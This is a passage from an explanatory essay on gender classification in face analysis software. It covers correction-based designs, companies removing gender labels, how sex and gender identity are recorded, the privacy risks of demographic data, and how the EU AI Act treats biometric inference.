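The researchers hope that corrections will improve the software. Users could choose to donate their photographs and answers, and the developers would check perhaps once a year whether the system had become accurate enough for non-binary people to justify an update. Quaresmini and Zanotti expect the system's usefulness *U* at time *t* to follow

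*U*(*t*) ∝ *A*(*t*) / *L*(*t*)

where *A* is its accuracy and *L* measures how incomplete its list of genders has become. If both doubled, the system would be no more useful than before. This is a hypothesis, and the researchers have not tested it. They have built a prototype for internal use but have reported no results from it, so there is no evidence yet that users would notice the prompt, correct the label or feel better for having done so.

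The system also leaves most of the correcting to the people it misclassifies most often. At the average error rates that Scheuerman and colleagues measured, about three in ten trans men would have to correct their label, compared with one in 40 of the #man group, and so would every non-binary user. Quaresmini and Zanotti recognise that this burden may be unjust and leave the question for later work.

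They accept that their system is slower and less automatic than ordinary gender recognition, and consider this necessary for fairness. But a form with the same three options would take up the same space on the screen and would not start by misgendering anyone. The prediction saves a little effort for people it classifies correctly, which is a weak reason to analyse everybody's face.

### Taking the label away

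Some companies have stopped offering gender labels. In February 2020 Google told developers that its image-labelling service would tag people as "person" instead of "man" or "woman", because appearance does not reveal gender. In June 2022 Microsoft announced that it would withdraw several estimates from its face analysis service, including gender, age and emotional state, and gave existing customers a year to stop using them. Microsoft also planned to withdraw its estimates of hair and make-up, although Scheuerman and colleagues had recommended labelling such features instead of gender.

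Removing gender labels from a product takes little effort and protects everyone the product would have misgendered. But it doesn't change what other suppliers do, and in 2025 Quaresmini and Zanotti still described gender classification as a standard feature of commercial systems.

Removing gender labels also does not stop general-purpose models from using gender, as Xiang and colleagues showed with two models that are now several years old. They asked BLIP-2, which answers questions about pictures, why a person was likeable. The question did not mention gender, but the model often gave answers such as "because she is a woman". They also gave CLIP, which matches pictures with text, a choice of descriptions, some of which left gender unspecified. CLIP chose an unspecified one for 69% of people who use he/him but only 38% of those who use she/her.

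Deleting a label can also hide an error without fixing it. Andrus and Villeneuve mention in *Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness* that Google removed the tag "gorilla" after its software had applied it to photographs of Black people. This stopped a grave insult but did not make the software better at recognising Black people. Removing "man" and "woman" is easier to defend, because Google's objection was that a person's gender cannot be determined from a picture, however good the software.

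A company can stop showing a label to customers and still use it in private tests. If it deletes the test labels too, it can no longer check whether the rest of its software works equally well for women and men. Andrus and Villeneuve give an example from the Covid-19 pandemic, when the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention asked for the race of everyone treated for symptoms, but local and state records often left it out. These gaps largely hid the particular vulnerability of Black, Indigenous and Latino people until data collection and estimation improved.

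### Sex, gender identity or pronouns

Governments disagree about what a gender question should record. In 2022, Hazirbas and colleagues counted 17 countries, including the United States, that recognised a non-binary option on passports. The US agency that handles job discrimination complaints was also adding a non-binary option. In January 2025 an executive order reversed US policy. It defined sex as an unchangeable biological classification, either male or female, and required federal agencies to offer only those two options on forms and to stop asking about gender identity.

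A March 2025 review for the UK government by the sociologist Alice Sullivan also recommended that public bodies record sex by default and ask about gender identity separately. Its main argument is about data quality. Some forms had merged the two or replaced one with the other, so researchers could not tell what "female" meant or compare the figures with earlier ones. Sex matters for many diseases and for pregnancy discrimination, and even a few misclassified people can distort the figures for a small group.

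People who prefer to record gender identity argue that it describes how people live and that asking about sex at birth can force trans people to reveal private information. Pinney and colleagues add that sex is not a simple biological fact, since scientists and policymakers decide how to classify bodies. This argument is stronger for borderline cases than for most people, whose bodily characteristics are usually typical of one sex.

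The choice determines what a tester can find out, as the table shows.

| Question | A trans man's likely answer | A non-binary person's likely answer | What the tester cannot learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex at birth | Female | Female or male | Whether software misgenders trans people |
| Gender identity | Man | Non-binary | Whether trans men fare worse than other men |
| Pronouns | He/him | They/them, or others | Who is trans, or anyone's gender for certain |
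| Sex at birth and gender identity | Female, man | Female or male, non-binary | How strangers see the person |

The measured accuracy of gender classification software depends on whether the correct label is taken to be a person's gender or their sex at birth. The four services that Scheuerman and colleagues tested labelled 70.5% of trans men as male on average. For trans men, the services were therefore right 70.5% of the time if the correct label is gender, and 29.5% of the time if it is sex at birth. A developer who improved the second figure would make the software misgender more trans men.

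Asking two questions solves much of this problem. The table shows a common form, which asks about sex at birth and current gender. Pinney and colleagues describe another from the Williams Institute, a research centre. It asks whether people identify as men or women, then whether they are transgender. They report criticism that this version is too reductive, and warn that it may not suit small studies. A study of 200 people might include only one or two trans people, which is too few to analyse and makes them easy to identify.

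Meta's and Sony's datasets handle the same trade-off differently. The answers to Meta's question show who is trans, so a tester could in principle measure how software treats trans people, but this information is attached to a video of the person's face. Sony's data doesn't distinguish a trans woman who uses she/her from any other woman who does. This protects her privacy but makes it impossible to tell whether a system fails trans women in particular.

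Critics of merged categories have a strong case for recording sex and gender in separate columns. Their case does not justify forbidding the gender column, as the American order does for federal forms. Medical studies often need data on sex at birth, but tests of face software normally do not, because a camera cannot record it.

### The risks of recording more

Andrus and Villeneuve accept that fairness tests usually need data about people's identities, but they argue that collecting more of it is not always the right solution. Someone who learns that a person is gay or Indigenous can use the information to discriminate against them. Wrong or ill-fitting labels can misrepresent people, and a company may use the data in ways its customers did not expect. They also mention that a company risks a public backlash if people discover it has been guessing their identities, as happened when Facebook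 inferred users' "ethnic affinity".

The careful design of Sony's FHIBE dataset reduces these risks but doesn't remove them. Sony publishes disability, pregnancy, height and weight only as totals for the whole dataset, and the terms of use forbid users to identify anyone. Participants can withdraw their pictures and keep the money, and Sony has promised to replace withdrawn images where it can. Still, the dataset links public photographs to ancestry and pronouns, and Hutiri and Hoag acknowledge that nobody can guarantee anonymity. Xiang and colleagues also note that altered copies of other datasets continued to circulate after their makers retracted them, and the same could happen to a withdrawn picture.

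Other risks affect whole communities, including people who never gave any data. Andrus and Villeneuve warn that companies may expand surveillance in the name of fairness. A supplier whose face recognition works badly on Black people might collect many more photos of Black people, then sell the improved product to the police. Consent from each person photographed would not prevent this. They also worry about who decides what counts as unfair. A bank might ask customers for their race and use it only to compare approval rates, when the customers had complained about interest rates.

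They consider two kinds of remedy: methods that protect privacy and arrangements that give people a say in how an organisation uses their data. LinkedIn's encrypted system is an example of the first, but LinkedIn members do not choose which disparities it tests for.

Companies also have selfish reasons not to ask. A firm that finds discrimination in its own software may become legally liable if it has no plan to fix it. Andrus and Villeneuve report that legal teams generally advise against collecting demographic data unless the law requires it. Privacy can therefore be an excuse as well as a genuine concern.

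### European rules

European Union data protection law treats race as sensitive information. Andrus and Villeneuve write that, in effect, companies can collect it only under strict conditions of meaningful consent. Sony designed its consent forms to meet these rules, and Xiang and colleagues believe FHIBE is the first public dataset of its kind to include pictures taken in the EU with people's consent.

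The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans systems that use biometric data, such as an image of a face, to sort individuals by characteristics including their supposed race, religion or sexual orientation. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025. It exempts the labelling or filtering of lawfully acquired biometric datasets. A shop therefore may not use a camera to deduce each customer's race, but a developer may be able to label a lawfully acquired set of test pictures by race to check that it is balanced.

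The Act's list of banned inferences does not include gender. It treats software that sorts people by sensitive or protected attributes as high-risk, which brings duties such as risk management and human oversight. Gender recognition most likely belongs in this class, because EU law protects people from discrimination based on sex. The Act therefore treats race and gender more differently than Keyes would, since Keyes objects to any system that assigns gender without consent.

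The 2024 text also lets providers of high-risk systems process sensitive data to detect and correct bias, but only where strictly necessary. They must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be good enough. They may not pass the sensitive data to anyone else, and they must delete it once they have corrected the bias or the storage period has ended. These conditions protect the people in the data but also prevent outsiders from repeating the test. A public benchmark such as FHIBE allows independent checks but needs a different legal basis, which for FHIBE is the consent of everyone in the pictures.
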